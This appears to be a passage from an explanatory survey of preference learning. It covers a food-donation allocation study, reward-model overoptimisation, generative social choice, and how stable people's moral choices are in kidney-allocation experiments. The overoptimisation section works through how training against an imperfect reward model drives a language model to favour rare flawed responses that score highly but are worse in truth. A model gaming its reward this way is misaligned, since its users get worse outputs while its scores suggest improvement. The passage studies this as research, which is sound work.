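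Fifteen participants also wrote their own rules that gave points for each feature. The researchers then asked everyone the same 50 new questions about pairs of recipients, described by the same features as before, and counted how often each kind of model predicted their answers. Random guessing would be right half the time. The results cover 14 people.

| | Learned model | Participant's own rules |
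|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 83% | 78% |
| Lowest | 56% | 68% |
| Highest | 94% | 92% |
| People with accuracy of 90% or more | 7 | 1 |

The accuracy of about 90% often associated with this system applies only to the better half of the models. One volunteer's learned model was 56% accurate, little better than chance, while the same person's rules reached 80%. With only 50 questions per person, a model that scores 90% could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 80% and 96%.

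The comparison also somewhat favours the learned models, because many participants had updated their learned model after writing their rules, so it reflected their latest thinking. Lee and colleagues make no general claim about which method is more accurate.

More flexible models were less accurate on comparisons held out of training. Several participants gave the most points to medium-sized organisations, a preference that a linear formula can't represent. Adding squared features let the models follow such preferences more closely but slightly lowered their held-out accuracy. Accuracy kept falling as the researchers added higher powers and products of features, up to degree four. The degree-four models had several hundred weights, fitted to perhaps a hundred answers. Thurstone-Mosteller models did better than Plackett-Luce models.

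The test uses pairs of randomly generated recipients. In practice, the system ranks hundreds of real organisations and shows a dispatcher the top twelve, and the researchers did not ask participants to rank lists of that length. Neighbours in a ranking are harder to order than random pairs, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether a model picks the right twelve.

### What the participants thought of their models

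Participants cared about more than accuracy. Researchers showed each of the 15 people who had completed the study graphs of both models, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

One of the five, who worked for a shelter and food pantry, didn't consider his learned model a better account of what he wanted, even though it had predicted 90% of his answers and his own rules had predicted only 76%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

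An employee of the food rescue, by contrast, chose the learned model over the rules she had written, which she decided were idealistic. She had favoured poor areas when writing the rules, but when comparing pairs she thought of real deliveries and gave weight to travel time. Both methods covered the same features, so the way the researchers put the question affected which preferences she expressed.

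Participants generally considered the Borda count fair, but all except one wanted votes weighted by people's roles. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the food rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Most were glad that a dispatcher still made the final decision, since the dispatcher might know things that weren't in the database.

Lee and colleagues then ran the complete system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

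| | Dispatchers | Voters' models |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Donations received by the less-favoured half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |

The models spread donations more evenly without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random would have produced a Gini index of 32, so some concentration is unavoidable given opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepts. These results show that the system served the goals participants had named. Nobody asked participants to make the 1,760 decisions themselves, so it's unknown whether they would have made the same ones.

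### Why optimisation produces unfamiliar responses

Developers can measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out of training, and the 2025 experiments with ensembles of reward models did so with new prompts from the same datasets. But developers then use the reward model's scores to train the language model, which starts to produce responses unlike those in the test.

Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the change. If developers penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, and training finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of a response y is proportional to

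original probability of y × e^(t × r(y)),

where r(y) is its score and t is larger when the penalty is weaker. Because the score is in the exponent, a rare response with an inflated score can become common.

Suppose the original model writes three kinds of response to a prompt. Nearly 90% are ordinary, with a reward model score and a true quality of 0. Another 10% are good, with a score and a true quality of 2. One in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, so its score is 4 but its true quality is −1.

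| t | Share of flawed responses | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 1.82 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 28% | 2.53 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 75% | 3.50 | −0.25 |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones, and quality rises almost as fast as the score. Later it replaces good responses with flawed ones that score higher, and quality falls below its starting point.

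Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and optimised against the smaller ones. As optimisation went on, the scores from the large model rose and then fell, while those from the smaller models kept rising.

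A conventional test would barely detect the problem in the example. A test set of 5,000 pairs written by the original model would contain about one flawed response, so the reward model could misjudge every such response and still look almost perfect. The same number of pairs written by the model trained with t = 2 would contain about 450. A developer who collects new comparisons after each round of training can therefore find errors that were too rare to matter before. But further training against the corrected scores may uncover other errors. New comparisons also can't correct an error about something the reward model doesn't represent, such as whether a cited source exists.

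### Statements nobody has rated

Language models can also predict what a particular person would think of a newly written statement. Generative social choice, a method for summarising a group's opinions, depends on this ability. A language model writes candidate statements, predicts how strongly each participant would agree with them, and helps select a few that represent the group.

Results on past elections, such as the 85% accuracy for votes in 2020, are a poor guide to how accurate predictions are for options left out of training. People had already written at length about that election, including how different groups voted, while no such record exists for a new statement.

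A fairer test would hold out whole statements from training and have participants rate them. It would also need a baseline, because some statements are popular with nearly everyone. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a program with no information about them can be right 80% of the time by always predicting agreement. The important measures are how far a model exceeds that figure and whether it correctly identifies the people who disagree.

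### People who change their answers

Even a perfect model of someone's preferences will mispredict an answer if the person would give a different one tomorrow. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers. They asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. They repeated six of the choices with the patients and features in a different order.

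The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who answered at least half the questions. Each repeated choice appeared twice per session, so a participant could see it up to 20 times. The researchers defined a person's stability as the share of times that person picked whichever patient they chose more often, which can range from 50% to 100%.

| Years of life gained | Elderly dependants | Years waiting | Work hours after transplant | Weight | People's choices | Average stability |
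|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 10 | 1 or 0 | 5 or 5 | 30 or 0 | overweight or morbidly obese | 99.7% to 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 25 or 20 | 2 or 1 | 5 or 7 | 10 or 30 | normal or overweight | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| 10 or 20 | 1 or 0 | 5 or 3 | 20 or 40 | underweight or obese | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| 5 or 10 | 0 or 2 | 7 or 3 | 20 or 30 | normal or obese | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

On the choices that divided people, individuals also contradicted themselves 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never contradicted themselves on any of the six. In the smaller study, which used simpler descriptions, stability was higher, between 90% and 95%, on the choices meant to be controversial. Both studies probably understate how much people vary, since those who dropped out or failed attention checks may have been less careful.

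This instability limits any model's accuracy. If someone picks one patient over another 86% of the time, a model can be right at most 86% of the time, by always predicting that patient. Two of the person's answers to the same question, drawn at random, agree only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The limit is much higher for easy choices, so a model's accuracy depends heavily on how many hard ones the test includes. An accuracy of 83% on food donations would be disappointing if most pairs were easy, but close to the best possible if most were hard.

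People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness, since they took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On the most evenly divided choice, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. The number of features that differed between the patients didn't explain the changes either. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores.

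A random utility model predicts this. In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, someone who picks one patient over another 86% of the time has a utility gap of about 1.1 between the two, and a smaller gap would mean more reversals. However, part of the correlation may arise because the researchers also fit the models to the repeated choices, which made up a fifth of the questions.

Random utility can't account for a change of mind. A person who chose one patient throughout the first week and the other throughout the second would have a stability of 50%, the same as someone who tossed a coin every time. The coin-tosser has no preference for a model to learn, but the other person has a clear preference each week, and a model fitted to the first week would get the second wrong. Boerstler and colleagues found significant differences between the predictions of models fitted to different sessions of the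 same person's answers, so some participants may have changed how they decided.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes separating deeply held views from passing ones by asking people repeatedly over time. This would reveal a change of mind, but not whether the system should follow the earlier view, the later one or an average of the two.

### What pairwise models miss about kidney decisions

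In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to learn how people reach such decisions. Each participant discussed which features should matter, chose between the two patients in each of three pairs, and explained their choices. The researchers took two of the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study because people had often changed their answers to them.

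Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear versions of a feature. The interviewers had told participants that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and four of them counted time on the waiting list only when it fell within that range. Three cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many.

Many participants also ignored small differences, which can produce preferences that no utility function can represent. Suppose someone ignores a difference of five years of life or less and instead chooses the patient with more dependants. Patient x would gain 20 years and has no dependants, y would gain 15 and has one, and z would gain 10 and has two. This person prefers y to x and z to y, because both differences in years are too small to count. But x would gain ten years more than z, so the person prefers x to z. These preferences form a cycle, so a model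 that gives each patient a score can't match all three.

Some explanations depended on facts missing from the descriptions. Two participants gave priority to patients with young dependants, and others wanted to know whether obesity had a genetic or social cause. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information might change them. Four changed an opinion during the interview. A standard model would treat the effects of missing facts, uncertainty and changed opinions as noise.

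Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and people's explanations of their choices may not describe how they made them. A linear model can also predict a person's choices well without following the same steps. In the food-donation study, participants' own rules were often step-wise, yet simple linear models predicted their answers better on average.

The difference matters more when a new option lies outside the range of the old ones. Consider someone who gives weight to each year of waiting from the fifth onwards and none to earlier years. If all the patients in the training data have waited between five and ten years, a linear model can fit this person's choices perfectly, with a weight of, say, 0.5 per year. For two otherwise identical patients who have waited one year and four years, a Thurstone-Mosteller model with that weight predicts a 93% probability that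 the person would choose the one who has waited longer, although the person would be indifferent.
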